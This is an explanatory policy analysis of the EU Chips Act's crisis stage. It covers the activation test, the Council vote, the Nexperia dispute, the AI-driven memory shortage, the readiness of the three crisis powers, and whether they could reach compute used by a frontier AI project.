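# The crisis-stage powers of the EU Chips Act and their reach over AI compute

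## What is the Chips Act's crisis stage, and why ask about AI?

The EU Chips Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2023), supports semiconductor manufacturing in Europe and gives EU institutions emergency powers during chip shortages. It has been in force since September 2023. Most of it concerns research, funding and factories. A smaller part provides for a "crisis stage", a period of at most twelve months at a time in which the European Commission may demand information from chip companies, order certain factories to fill chosen orders first, and buy chips for member states.

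These powers matter for artificial intelligence because AI companies train and run their models on very large numbers of chips. Suppose a government in the EU comes to fear a frontier AI project, meaning an effort to train or run AI models at or beyond the most capable level. The company behind the project has 50,000 AI chips running in a data centre and another 50,000 on order. The government's lawyers look for a law that would let somebody stop the delivery or hand the chips already running to another user. The Chips Act is a natural place to start, since it lets a public authority intervene in the queue for chips. The company's lawyers have reason to read it too, because the company might lose its place in that queue during a shortage elsewhere in the economy, even if nobody fears its product.

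### Who acts in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and administers many of them. The Council of the EU is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, and is separate from the European Council, the summit of national leaders. Voters elect the European Parliament directly. For most laws, including the Chips Act, the Commission proposes a text, and Parliament and the Council must then both adopt the same version.

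The Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds governments and companies in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect mainly through laws that each country passes for itself. A chip factory therefore cannot refuse a lawful order under the Act on the grounds that its national parliament never voted for the Act.

The Council activates the crisis stage, on a proposal from the Commission, if a significant shortage of chips is seriously harming critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The Commission then uses the powers, with advice from the European Semiconductor Board, a body of member-state representatives that the Commission chairs. The worried government in the example is therefore one of 27 in the Council and has a seat on the Board, but the Act gives it no power to command a factory by itself.

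### Where the Act came from and how it is built

The Act grew out of the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. When the pandemic began, carmakers cut their orders, and chip factories gave the spare capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales then recovered sooner than the industry expected, and carmakers had to wait behind other customers for chips. Assembly lines across Europe stopped because they lacked parts that often cost a few euros. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a chips law in September 2021, and the Commission proposed it in February 2022. By the time Parliament and Council signed the text on 13 September 2023, the shortage had largely eased.

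The European Parliament and the Council of the EU explained the Chips Act in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasons that open an EU law. They wrote that the disruption had exposed long-standing weaknesses, in particular a strong dependence on other countries for the design and manufacture of chips. They favoured acting at EU level because chip factories cluster in a few regions while the industries that use chips are spread across the Union, so 27 separate national responses to a shortage could create barriers inside the single market.

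The Act has three parts, which EU documents call pillars. Pillar I, the Chips for Europe Initiative, pays for research and for the step from laboratory to factory. It covers a shared design platform, pilot lines where companies can test new manufacturing processes, work on quantum chips, competence centres in the member states, and a fund for young companies. Pillar II aims at security of supply. It creates a legal status for "first-of-a-kind" plants, either as an integrated production facility or as an open EU foundry. A plant has to apply for the status, and the duty to take priority orders in a crisis comes with it. Pillar III contains the monitoring of the chip market and the crisis stage, with its three powers:

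- Information requests (Article 25): the Commission may require companies in the semiconductor supply chain to tell it about such things as their production capacity and current disruptions.
- Priority-rated orders (Article 26): the Commission may oblige certain producers to accept an order for crisis-relevant products and fill it before their other commitments.
- Common purchasing (Article 27): the Commission may buy crisis-relevant products on behalf of member states that ask it to.

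"Crisis-relevant products" are semiconductors, intermediate products and materials that the crisis has hit and that a critical sector needs for its crucial functions.

The Chips Act's legal authority comes from two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Pillar I rests on Article 173(3), which allows the EU to support the competitiveness of industry without harmonising national laws. The supply and crisis rules rest on Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. The crisis powers therefore have an economic purpose, which is to keep scarce chips flowing to the sectors that need them most, rather than to address a government's concerns about what one buyer will do with its chips.

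Reviews of the Act's first three years have more to report on building than on crisis management. Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, a briefing from the Parliament's Ex-Post Evaluation Unit, credited the Act with five pilot lines, the competence centres, the beginnings of the design platform and a mechanism for coordination and crisis response. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), the plan for a successor law, put the public and private money committed to production facilities at over €52 billion. EPRS, the Parliament's in-house research service, described the results as mixed in *Chips act 2.0* (2026), since the Act was meant to help raise Europe's share of the world market to 20% by 2030 and the EU still accounts for less than 10% of production. According to a Commission footnote, that last figure is based on the revenues of companies headquartered in the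 EU, including makers of equipment and materials, so it excludes foreign-owned plants in the EU.

### How AI compute comes about

Companies such as Nvidia, or Google for its own data centres, design AI accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. These companies usually own no chip factory. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, builds the chips on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps that take several months; the Taiwanese company TSMC does this for most of the leading accelerators. Other firms, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory close together on a shared base. A shortfall at any of these steps holds up the finished accelerator, so extra wafers are of little use to a buyer if other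 customers have already taken the memory or packaging capacity.

Server makers then combine accelerators with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. An operator installs thousands of these servers in a data centre, secures a power supply that may match a town's, and links the machines so that they can work on a single training run. Some AI developers own their sites, but many rent capacity from a cloud company, by the hour or under contracts that run for years, and may never own an accelerator. The Act's terms cover the early stages better than the late ones. The "semiconductor supply chain", as the Act uses the term, ends with packaging. The wider "semiconductor value chain" also includes building chips into end products and recycling. Renting out computing time falls outside the first term and fits the second loosely at best.

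AI was a minor concern when the European Commission drafted the 2023 Chips Act, but official attention has since shifted towards it. The Act's first recital lists smartphones, cars, health, energy, communications and automation among the uses of chips. The first sentence of the Commission's 2026 proposal includes the data centres behind "the artificial intelligence (AI) revolution".

The market explains much of the change. According to an EPRS briefing, global chip revenues were $796 billion in 2025, and forecasters expect $1.51 trillion in 2026 and $1.91 trillion in 2027, with growth coming mainly from AI infrastructure, high-bandwidth memory and accelerated computing. EPRS also expects AI-related components to make up more than 70% of the market by 2030. These forecasts may prove wrong, but the older forecast used in the Commission's proposal was too low, putting 2025 revenues at $700.9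 billion.

Growth on that scale makes a new kind of shortage plausible. In 2021 carmakers lost out to laptop makers. Next time, AI companies could buy up the memory or factory time that hospitals, grid operators or carmakers need. The Commission would then look at an AI project's orders among the first things, regardless of whether anyone thought the project was safe.

### Redirecting, withholding and the machines already running

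Redirecting chips means sending them, or the capacity to make them, to another user. Withholding chips means keeping them from a particular user, regardless of who else receives them. The two often look the same to the company that loses a delivery, but they call for different laws.

Export controls are the familiar way to withhold chips. When the United States bars the sale of advanced accelerators to buyers in China, it does not need to find another customer for them. A priority-rated order instead moves the order of a customer who needs chips, such as a maker of hospital equipment, to the front of the queue. Other orders move back, possibly including an AI company's, but that delay is a side effect. The AI company can wait until the priority order is complete or buy from a producer that has not received one. An official who wanted to use priority-rated orders to keep chips from an AI project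 would have to find a genuine competing need for the same product, large enough to absorb the supply and lasting as long as the danger from the project.

It also matters whether the chips are already in use or still on order. In the example, a power over factories might delay the 50,000 accelerators on order. That could hurt the company, since developers commonly want more compute for each new model than for the last. But it would not affect the 50,000 already in the data centre, which the company could keep using for training. To reach those, an authority would need a power to requisition property, order a shutdown, or make a cloud company end a rental contract or give the capacity to a different customer.

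Priority-rated orders and common purchasing appear to be tools for redirecting new production. The worried government wants to withhold installed machines from a single user. Redirecting new production is the easiest of the possible tasks and the furthest from that aim.

### Where Chips Act 2.0 stands

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 (COM(2026) 504), which would repeal and replace the 2023 Act. The proposal would keep the three pillars but replace the present statuses in Pillar II with two new ones, called European semiconductor technology initiative and strategic project. The Commission wanted to solve two problems, weak crisis preparedness and overdependence on foreign chips, and conceded that "significant gaps remain" in the EU's ability to deal with supply crises. The proposal would keep information requests, priority-rated orders and common purchasing in some form.

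Parliament and the Council decide on the proposal on an equal footing (European Parliament, *Chips Act 2.0*). In Parliament, it went to the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), according to EPRS's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). In the Council, officials from the member states took it up first. The Commission presented Pillars I and II to their industry working party on 8 July, according to a document listed in the Austrian Parliament's entry *Draft proposal for a Regulation on a framework of measures* (2026). Ministers held a debate on 24 September (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026). The summary of the industry ministers' 3 December meeting in the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) lists debates on other files, including industrial and procurement laws, but does not mention chips.

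The most recent recorded procedural change was on 19 November 2026. The proposal was still at first reading that day, the stage when Parliament and the Council work out their initial positions, according to BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), an automated tracker of EU legislation that warns of possible errors.

In a joint declaration of 24 April 2026, the three institutions set the second quarter of 2027 as the target for final adoption. In October, they renewed their general commitment to timely delivery in the Council of the EU's *Steady progress on the 'One Europe, One Market' Roadmap* (2026). The Commission had missed two dates for publishing the proposal, first the first quarter of 2026 and then 27 May. Until Parliament and Council agree on a text and it takes effect, any chip crisis in the EU falls under the 2023 Act.

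## What must happen before the crisis stage can be switched on?

The Commission has none of the three emergency powers until the Council votes to activate the crisis stage. Articles 19 to 23 of the European Union's *Chips Act* (2023) set out the steps that lead to the vote, from routine market research to an emergency meeting of the Board. They contain no deadline in days or weeks, and the strictest time limit before the vote is "without undue delay".

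### From routine monitoring to an alert

The process begins with a mapping exercise under Article 19, in which the Commission works with the European Semiconductor Board to analyse which products and infrastructure in the EU depend on chips, what the main user industries need, and where the supply chain relies on foreign technology. The Commission uses public and commercial data first. If those fall short, it may send questions to companies, which do not have to answer.

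The Commission then uses the map to draw up a list of early-warning indicators, and must review it at least every two years. Recital 48 suggests indicators such as unusually long delivery times, price jumps beyond the normal range, forecasts of demand in the EU and worldwide, export restrictions, natural disasters, and takeovers of important suppliers. Several of these would change if AI companies bought up most of the world's memory chips, so the Commission could notice the effects of an AI boom even if it wasn't looking for them.

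Article 20 requires regular monitoring against these indicators. Member states also watch the "key market actors" on their territory, the companies in the chip supply chain whose failure would do the most damage. Under Article 21, a government identifies them by considering how many EU companies rely on a supplier, the supplier's market share, and whether customers have an alternative. Lotito found that the monitoring so far concentrates on manufacturers and customs data, while information about equipment, distributors and downstream users remains fragmented. This gap matters because the legal test for a crisis depends on what happens to downstream users such as hospitals.

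Under Article 22, a national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption in chip supply must alert the Commission, which may also act on its own indicators or on a warning from a foreign partner. The Commission must then call an extraordinary meeting of the Board, even if the disruption is still only a risk. At the meeting, the national representatives discuss how severe the disruption is, whether to start the activation procedure, and whether governments should buy chips jointly as a precaution. The Commission must also consult the non-EU countries concerned and ask national authorities how well prepared their key market actors are.

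A government that fears an AI project could use these steps to raise the subject of chips. Its national authority could send an alert if it had information about a supply risk, and any member state may ask for an extraordinary Board meeting. But the Board only advises, and the government cannot itself put a proposal to the Council.

### The two conditions for a crisis

The Commission next assesses whether a semiconductor crisis exists. Article 23(1) contains two conditions, and both must hold:

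- **Shortage, point (a).** There are "serious disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain", or else there are "serious obstacles to trade in semiconductors within the Union". Either way, the result must be "significant shortages" of semiconductors, intermediate products or materials.
- **Harm, point (b).** The shortages "prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products" that critical sectors use. They do so to such an extent that the sectors' functioning would suffer a "serious detrimental effect", given what those sectors mean for society, the economy and the security of the EU.

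The Act does not define most of the important terms. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, lists "serious disruptions", "serious obstacles", "significant shortages", "essential products" and "serious detrimental effect" as undefined, and concludes that the Commission has considerable room for interpretation. The Act does not specify what percentage of unmet demand makes a shortage significant, or how many weeks a disruption must last to be serious. It does define the semiconductor supply chain and the critical sectors.

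Much of the limit on the test therefore comes from the list of critical sectors. Annex IV, as printed in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2023), has thirteen entries: health, drinking water, waste water, food, energy, transport, space, banking, financial market infrastructure, digital infrastructure, public administration, defence, and security. Carmaking is absent, although idle car plants were a main reason for passing the Act. This means that lost car production, which manufacturers feared during the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, cannot satisfy the harm condition by itself.

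Digital infrastructure is the critical sector that matters most for AI. Recital 63 links the list of critical sectors to the sectors and subsectors in the annex of Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the EU's law on the resilience of critical entities. That annex includes providers of cloud computing and data-centre services under digital infrastructure. A cloud company that rents accelerators to AI developers may therefore belong to a critical sector, and its chip shortage could count towards a crisis.

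Article 23 requires disruptions and shortages that exist now and already "prevent" the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products. The damage to the sector as a whole need not have happened yet, since it is enough that the shortages "would have" a serious effect. The Commission may therefore act before hospitals begin to close wards, but a forecast that chips will run out next year does not satisfy Article 23, even if it justifies an alert under Article 22.

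### What counts as evidence

Under Article 23(2), the Commission may propose activation only if its assessment provides "concrete and reliable evidence". The Act does not define these words either. A sensible reading is that concrete evidence concerns identifiable products and users, such as a particular memory chip, the scanner manufacturers that cannot obtain it, and the hospitals waiting for repairs. Reliable evidence would come from sources the Commission can check, such as order books and delivery records. Freshfields considers the standard a meaningful safeguard because mere suspicion or speculative risk would not meet it.

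Recitals 58 and 59 refer to "concrete, serious and reliable" evidence, but the article omits "serious". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot add a condition that its articles lack. The omission probably matters little in practice, since the Commission must show serious disruptions and serious harm anyway.

The European Commission needs good evidence to open the crisis stage, but according to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU has no binding means of collecting information directly from companies until that stage is open. The Commission and the member states once tried to assess how vulnerable the supply of advanced chips was, using surveys, workshops and interviews. Companies did not have to provide data, and the results lacked the detail needed to identify critical dependencies and bottlenecks.

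Even with good evidence, the Commission need not propose activation. When assessing the situation, it must consider how the crisis stage would help or hurt the chip industry and the critical sectors. It must also consult the Board, and then it "may" make a proposal. For example, it could find that both conditions hold but still decide against activation because it expects the announcement to set off panic buying.

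Chips Act 2.0 would keep this test. Freshfields found that the proposed Article 39 carries over the two conditions "essentially verbatim", along with the requirement of concrete and reliable evidence and the Council's vote. The main change is that, after an alert, the Commission could require companies to supply information before the crisis stage is activated. The Commission also plans a "blueprint" by the second quarter of 2027, which would set out procedures and responsibilities before and during a chip crisis.

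### The vote in the Council

The Council decides by qualified majority, as defined in Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union. At least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, must vote in favour. Those states must also contain at least 65% of the EU's population, or about 293 million of some 450 million people. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Any 13 states can block a proposal, because only 14 are then left to support it. The 13 smallest have about a tenth of the EU's population. A smaller group can block a proposal if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population, about 158 million people. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the population but cannot block a proposal on their own, because there are only three of them. Germany and France could block one with Austria and Belgium.

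A government that fears an AI project would need at least 14 allies, including enough large states to reach 65% of the EU's population. It would have to persuade them that chips are short and that critical sectors are suffering, since those are the grounds on which the Council may act. Ministers could still refuse a well-documented proposal, because Article 23(3) provides only that the Council "may" activate the stage.

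The Council's decision must set how long the crisis stage lasts, up to twelve months. The European Parliament has no vote on activation, but the Commission reports to it and to the Board at least every three months during the crisis stage.

To prolong the stage, the Commission must find concrete and reliable evidence that the conditions still hold, consult the Board again and make a new proposal before the period expires. The Council votes by the same majority. The Act allows more than one renewal and sets no maximum for the total. The twelve-month limit appears only in the paragraph on the first activation, and a renewal need only be "limited and specified" in length. On a strict reading, the Council could therefore prolong the stage for more than a year at once, though it would have to justify that as proportionate.

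Ending the crisis stage early also starts with the Commission, which must consult the Board and assess during the crisis whether termination is appropriate. The Council may then end the stage. Article 23(5) does not repeat the voting rule, so the treaties' general rule of qualified majority applies. Whether the stage ends early or on schedule, every measure under the three powers lapses immediately. A factory halfway through a priority-rated order would presumably no longer have to put that order first. Within six months of the scheduled end date, the Commission must update its mapping and monitoring with what it learned.

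### Why the Council holds the switch

The Commission originally wanted to activate the crisis stage itself. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46* reproduces its February 2022 proposal, which differed from the final Act in several ways:

| | Commission proposal, 2022 | Act as adopted, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who activates the stage | The Commission, subject to a committee of national officials | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
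| Effects of the shortage | Either significant delays or negative effects in an important economic sector, or a lack of essential products in critical sectors | A lack of essential products in critical sectors, with serious harm to how those sectors function |
| Evidence required by the article | Concrete, serious and reliable | Concrete and reliable |
| Longest first period | No limit | 12 months |

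Under the proposal, the committee of national officials would have followed the EU's "examination procedure", in which a qualified majority against a draft stops it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can normally go ahead unless at least 14 states are opposed. In urgent cases, the proposal would have let the Commission act first and the committee vote afterwards. Opponents of a crisis stage would therefore have had to organise a majority against it, whereas under the final Act its supporters need a qualified majority in favour, which undecided governments make harder to reach.

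The institutions agreed on the new text in informal negotiations, and Parliament adopted it on 11 July 2023 as a single compromise amendment, according to the Council of the European Union. In recital 60, EU legislators justified giving the decision to the Council by citing the "sensitive nature" of activation and the significant impact that the emergency measures might have on private companies. They had to give a reason because, under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the power to implement EU laws normally goes to the Commission, and the Council may receive it only in "duly justified specific cases" or in foreign policy.

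The change and the narrower test both made the crisis stage harder to activate. In 2022 the Commission wanted the power to act when chip shortages caused significant delays in any important industry, including carmaking. Companies are now better protected against hasty activation, but industries outside Annex IV have lost one way of getting help.

### Three cases involving AI

No public source shows the Council applying Article 23 to AI, so the following cases are based on the wording of the Act.

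#### A blockade cuts off leading-edge chips

Suppose a military blockade stops exports from Taiwan, which the European Commission says makes over 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The shortage condition would be met once the stocks and shipments already in Europe ran low. It would not matter that the blockade is outside the Union, because the words "within the Union" apply to obstacles to trade. The Act's definition of the semiconductor supply chain has no geographical limit, and recital 9 mentions foreign export restrictions as a cause of supply disruptions.

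The harm condition needs more proof. Freshfields discussed a similar case, a severe disruption at the dominant maker of leading-edge chips, and wrote that both conditions could "arguably" be satisfied because sectors such as defence and digital infrastructure depend on those chips. That is plausible, but a data centre that receives no new accelerators can keep running its installed machines and only expands more slowly. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could point to telecom networks, military equipment or existing servers that technicians cannot repair for lack of parts. A real blockade would probably produce such examples quickly, since Taiwan also makes many older types of chip. Of the three cases, this one is the most likely to pass the whole test.

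#### AI buyers take the memory and packaging capacity

In the second case, every factory is running, but AI companies outbid all other buyers. The memory shortage that began in 2025 already shows this pattern. According to analysts' figures cited by the European Commission, supply meets 58% to 72% of demand for ordinary DRAM, the working memory in most electronics, depending on the period. In the hypothetical case, manufacturers of hospital scanners and grid controllers can no longer obtain parts.

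On the better reading of the Act, a shortage driven by demand can satisfy the shortage condition if it is large enough. The Act treats demand forecasts and price surges as possible warning signs, and recital 1 describes the shortages of the pandemic years, which shifts in demand helped to cause, as "unprecedented disruptions". A lawyer for the AI companies could still object that strong demand is not a "disruption", because the 2022 proposal listed a "significant fluctuation in demand" as a separate reason for an alert and the final Act dropped those words.

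Whether the harm condition is met depends on how bad the shortage becomes. If a scanner manufacturer pays three times the old price for memory but still delivers scanners, the shortage has not prevented their supply and the condition is not met. If memory makers shut down the production lines for older chips and the manufacturer can find none at any price, hospitals may go without new scanners or repairs. The harm condition can also be met then, if enough hospitals are affected. The Commission would not have to prove that the AI companies had done anything wrong, because the cause of a shortage matters only insofar as it is a disruption or a trade obstacle.

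#### A dangerous AI project, with no shortage

Finally, suppose that a company in the EU is training a model that its government believes could help terrorists build biological weapons, but chips are plentiful, no delivery is late and no critical sector lacks a part. The shortage condition is not met. Neither is the harm condition, because the harm must result from "such significant shortages".

The government cannot meet the test for the crisis stage by citing a security threat that has nothing to do with a chip shortage. Article 23(1) mentions the security of the Union, and security is one of the thirteen critical sectors, but the test uses security to measure how much damage a shortage would do. Unless a real shortage happens to provide a pretext, the Commission has no basis for a proposal to the Council, however strong its evidence about the model.

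A chip shortage caused by an AI model could meet the conditions for a crisis, just as one caused by a fire or an earthquake could. For example, the model might carry out a cyberattack that shut down chip factories. Recital 48 includes attacks among the events that the Commission may monitor. The Commission would still have to document the missing chips and the critical sectors that need them.

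## Have the crisis powers ever been used in a real shortage?

The Council had never activated the crisis stage as of 3 June 2026, according to the European Commission's evaluation of the Chips Act, published that day. The Commission had therefore never sent a binding information request, issued a priority-rated order or bought chips for member states under the Act.

Chips did run short during those years. The Commission wrote that some disruptions "did not qualify as a crisis", for instance because they affected sectors not covered by Annex IV. Two shortages were large enough to test the Act: the one arising from the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, and the memory shortage that AI data centres have driven since 2025.

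### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers buy in huge numbers. It produces wafers in Europe, ships them to China for low-cost assembly and packaging, and brings the finished chips back. In autumn 2025 the shipments back from China stopped.

- 30 September: The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs issued an order concerning Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a national law from 1952. The government announced it on 12 October.
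- 1 October: The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court for company disputes, took separate interim measures, which included suspending Nexperia's chief executive.
- Early October: The Chinese authorities imposed export controls on all of Nexperia's sites in China, so chips packaged there could not return to Europe.
- October: Companies in the EU, the United States and Japan warned of delayed and halted shipments. At the end of the month Honda stopped its car plant in Celaya, Mexico.
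- Early November: China eased the restrictions.
- 19 November: The Dutch minister suspended the order.
- December: Nexperia's available chips were moving again, but the Commission still saw uncertainties.

The European Commission found effects on the car industry in several member states. It used the European Semiconductor Board to exchange information with national governments during the dispute. Collecting evidence through all 27 governments would have been too slow, so the Commission set up a small subgroup of the Board, the Task Force on Situational Analysis. Eight member states volunteered experts for it (six, according to a footnote elsewhere in the same evaluation). These experts help the Commission gather and analyse evidence when a situation changes quickly, and they report to the full Board.

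The crisis stage was not activated, most likely because the harm condition was not met. Nexperia's customers faced a real shortage, and export controls had clearly disrupted the supply chain. But the damage the Commission recorded was in carmaking, which is not a critical sector. In its evaluation, the Commission discusses Nexperia directly after its remark about sectors outside Annex IV.

That explanation may be incomplete. Components as basic as Nexperia's also go into medical devices and power equipment, and a shortage of those products could have counted towards a crisis. To establish this, the Commission would have needed to know which manufacturers used the parts, how much stock they held and whether they could switch suppliers, but it had no power to demand that information before activation. The Commission itself cites Nexperia as an example of how little of the supply chain it can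 see. Officials may have concluded that critical sectors were safe, or they may have been unable to tell in time.

Activation would have been of limited help anyway. Binding information requests would have been useful at once, but a priority-rated order can move a customer up a factory's queue and cannot make China release a finished chip. In October 2025, in the middle of the dispute, the Commission granted the first four plants the status that obliges them to accept such orders. Common purchasing might have secured substitutes from other manufacturers for some public buyers, but the Commission had not finished preparing for that role. The export restrictions eased about five weeks after the Dutch order, which left little time to assess the evidence, consult the Board and hold a Council vote.

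### The memory shortage

The memory shortage has more to do with AI compute, since AI data centres are its main cause. The European Commission reported in its impact assessment for Chips Act 2.0 that demand from these data centres for working memory, or DRAM, exceeded supply in 2025 and drove prices up steeply. Manufacturers prioritised high-bandwidth memory and server DRAM, which earn higher margins, and this left less for other buyers. NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives, also became scarce, and most factories that make it were already near full capacity.

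The Commission measured the shortage by the share of demand that suppliers could meet. Its figures come from a February 2026 analysis by the market research firm IBS and cover six successive periods:

| Type of memory | Lowest share of demand met | Highest share of demand met |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM sold as separate chips | 58% | 72% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 56% | 66% |
| NAND flash sold as separate chips | 78% | 85% |
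| Solid-state drives | 75% | 82% |

High-bandwidth memory, which goes mainly into AI accelerators, has the lowest figures in the table. AI companies have therefore outbid other buyers and still cannot get all the memory they want. More wafers would not quickly end the shortage, because manufacturers also lack the equipment and plant space to stack and package the chips. The Commission expects DRAM and NAND capacity to fall short of demand until at least 2027, and warns that this may delay new data centres.

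The Commission also names device makers and consumers, who face higher costs and less secure supplies, but neither group is a critical sector. Delays to data centres come closer to affecting one, since digital infrastructure counts as a critical sector, but as in the blockade case, they slow expansion and leave installed machines running.

Even with the crisis stage active, the Commission would need a producer to use its powers on. None of the world's DRAM or NAND factory capacity is in Europe, and South Korea, China and Japan together hold 83.1% of memory manufacturing capacity. Up to June 2026, no AI company had lost its place in the queue for memory because of the Chips Act.

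It is unclear whether any government or company asked the Commission to propose activation over either memory or Nexperia. In the United States, the chip-industry association SEMI warned the Trump administration that intervening in the memory market would only worsen the shortage (Constantin, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*, July 2026). Many of SEMI's members sell equipment and materials to memory makers, so they have a commercial interest in avoiding intervention. Their objection still has some force in Europe, because a priority order does not create more memory and a public announcement may lead buyers to hoard. The Commission similarly withheld most of its monitoring results from companies partly because it feared that releasing them would cause an artificial jump in demand.

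### The rehearsal of November 2025

On 24 November 2025, a few weeks after China eased its controls on Nexperia, the Commission brought officials from all 27 member states to Brussels to talk through an invented crisis in a tabletop exercise. Some sat on the European Semiconductor Board, which would advise the Commission in a real one, and others on the Council's working party for industry, which would help prepare the ministers' decision.

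ChipDiplo, an EU-funded consortium that supports international cooperation on chips, wrote the scenario. It imagined a disruption at chip manufacturing hubs around the world. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, briefed each delegation on its own country. The officials then worked out how a shortage would affect sectors such as energy, health, digital infrastructure and defence, and discussed possible responses, including the tools in the Chips Act.

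The Commission concluded that Europe needs to prepare better and depend less on other countries, and that decision-makers need a mandate to collect precise, reliable data even before a crisis, so that they have a chance of preventing one. The second conclusion is more useful and matches what happened over Nexperia. The Commission also had some interest in reaching it, because it fits the new information powers the Commission wants in Chips Act 2.0.

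According to the evaluation, members of the Board responded "proactively and cooperatively, demonstrating readiness". But the exercise simulated the alerts and preventive steps that lead up to activation, so it could show only that officials know whom to call and are willing to work together. It did not test whether a factory would comply with a priority-rated order, how quickly the Commission could place a joint purchase, or whether 15 governments would vote for activation when some of their own companies stood to lose. The delegations also started with prepared briefings about their countries, whereas in a real disruption officials would have to spend much of their effort finding out what is missing and where.

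### What the monitoring misses

SCAN, a Commission monitoring tool, mainly uses customs data to track how far the EU and each member state depend on particular imported products. Customs data can show that Europe buys most of a certain component from one country, but not that a scanner manufacturer has three weeks of stock left or that a supplier has moved its production line to a different chip.

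In 2023 the Commission also set up an alert system for companies to report disruptions. Companies have made little use of it and get their early warnings from commercial networks. Only 32 of 93 respondents to the public consultation said their organisation had a system for monitoring its chip supply. Several member states have not submitted complete lists of their key market actors.

Some companies are reluctant to share supply data with others because they fear it could break competition law or expose trade secrets. National authorities told the European Commission that firms were also put off because nobody had made clear what the data were for, and one interviewee complained of duplicate requests from different Commission departments and governments. The Commission concluded that its limited view of the supply chain makes it "almost impossible to assess when to intervene". The industry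 already has the missing information, which is mostly about suppliers, production capacity and stocks.

The resources are small as well. The European Commission has around 20 people working on the entire Chips Act, while the US CHIPS Act office began with around 120. The Commission estimates that monitoring and coordination cost about €1.5 million a year for itself, €1.5 million for all national administrations together, and €0.6 million for companies. It signed a contract for outside analytical support in September 2025, two years after the Act took effect.

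Some large companies want the monitoring to go further. According to Lotito, Airbus and Air Liquide asked for a fuller map of the value chain that includes bottlenecks other than the chips themselves. Siemens wanted the Board to talk regularly with the industries that use chips. The evaluation also has little input from those industries, which would feel a shortage first, because its survey of industrial users drew only seven responses.

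### How ready are the three powers?

The Commission's own account of its toolbox, published in June 2026, is mixed:

| Power | Ready? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Yes | Nothing in law, but nobody had tested how the Commission would organise the data in a crisis |
| Priority-rated orders | No | Working factories, and a Commission act with the practical rules |
| Common purchasing | In law only | An internal procedure for the Commission to act as a central buyer |

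The European Commission expects the factories that could receive priority-rated orders to be operational only from 2028. If the Council had activated the crisis stage over Nexperia or memory, almost no factories could have received these orders, which are the best-known of the three crisis powers. The Commission also found that the Board had met ten times in plenary but had not yet examined the crisis tools, which are part of its mandate. Participants in consultation workshops said that the practical steps for using the tools were unclear. The Commission replied that the steps would vary from one crisis to the next, and that priority-rated orders or common purchasing might not work in some crises.

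In a 2025 report on the EU's chip strategy, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that the "crisis response mechanisms are not yet ready for deployment", as Lotito recounts. In response, the Council stressed the importance of completing them in June 2025. A year later, the Commission could cite four designated plants and one rehearsal, but priority-rated orders were still unusable.

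The Commission called the limitations of its evaluation "rather marginal". Lotito disagreed, describing the short observation period, about two years, as a central constraint that prevents a robust judgement on crisis mitigation, among other things. He also objected that the Commission partly filled the gap with stakeholders' expectations of Chips Act 2.0, mixing them with evidence about the original law. EPRS similarly thought the impact assessment could have said more about the limits of the data. These criticisms weaken the favourable findings more than the unfavourable ones, because the Commission has little reason to understate its own readiness, except perhaps to strengthen the case for new powers, and outsiders can check that the factories and rules are missing.

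It is harder to tell why the crisis stage has never been activated. The strict legal test may have worked as intended, keeping the Commission out of shortages that did not endanger critical sectors. The Commission may also have been unable to collect the necessary evidence, or may have seen little point in asking for powers it could not yet use. The Nexperia case contains signs of all three explanations. A government hoping to use the crisis stage against an AI project would therefore be relying on a procedure that had never been completed, even for the kind of emergency lawmakers had in mind.

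The Commission's crisis blueprint, due by the second quarter of 2027, should close some of the procedural gaps. According to the Commission's proposal for Chips Act 2.0, it will build on the 2025 exercise. It could save time in a case like Nexperia, when officials had to set up a task force as events unfolded. But the blueprint cannot give the Commission legal powers that the regulation lacks, and the factories for priority-rated orders would still be about a year from operation.

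## What could the Commission find out about AI chips and data centres?

Through information requests, the only crisis power ready for use, the Commission could learn a good deal about how many accelerators a factory can make and how long buyers wait, but very little about who runs those chips or for what purpose. Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023) applies to companies that help produce chips, and limits the requests to information about production.

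### How a request works

The procedure in Article 25 has five steps:

1. The Commission may first consult a representative group of companies about what it would be reasonable to ask. They take part voluntarily.
2. It drafts the request with the European Semiconductor Board.
3. National authorities give it their contact lists of chip companies, and it sends the request through a secure channel.
4. It sends a copy to the authority of the country where the company has its production site. That authority can also demand the answers.
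5. The company's owners or legal representatives must reply by the deadline in the request. The Act sets no minimum or maximum period, so the Commission could allow two days or two months, provided that this is proportionate.

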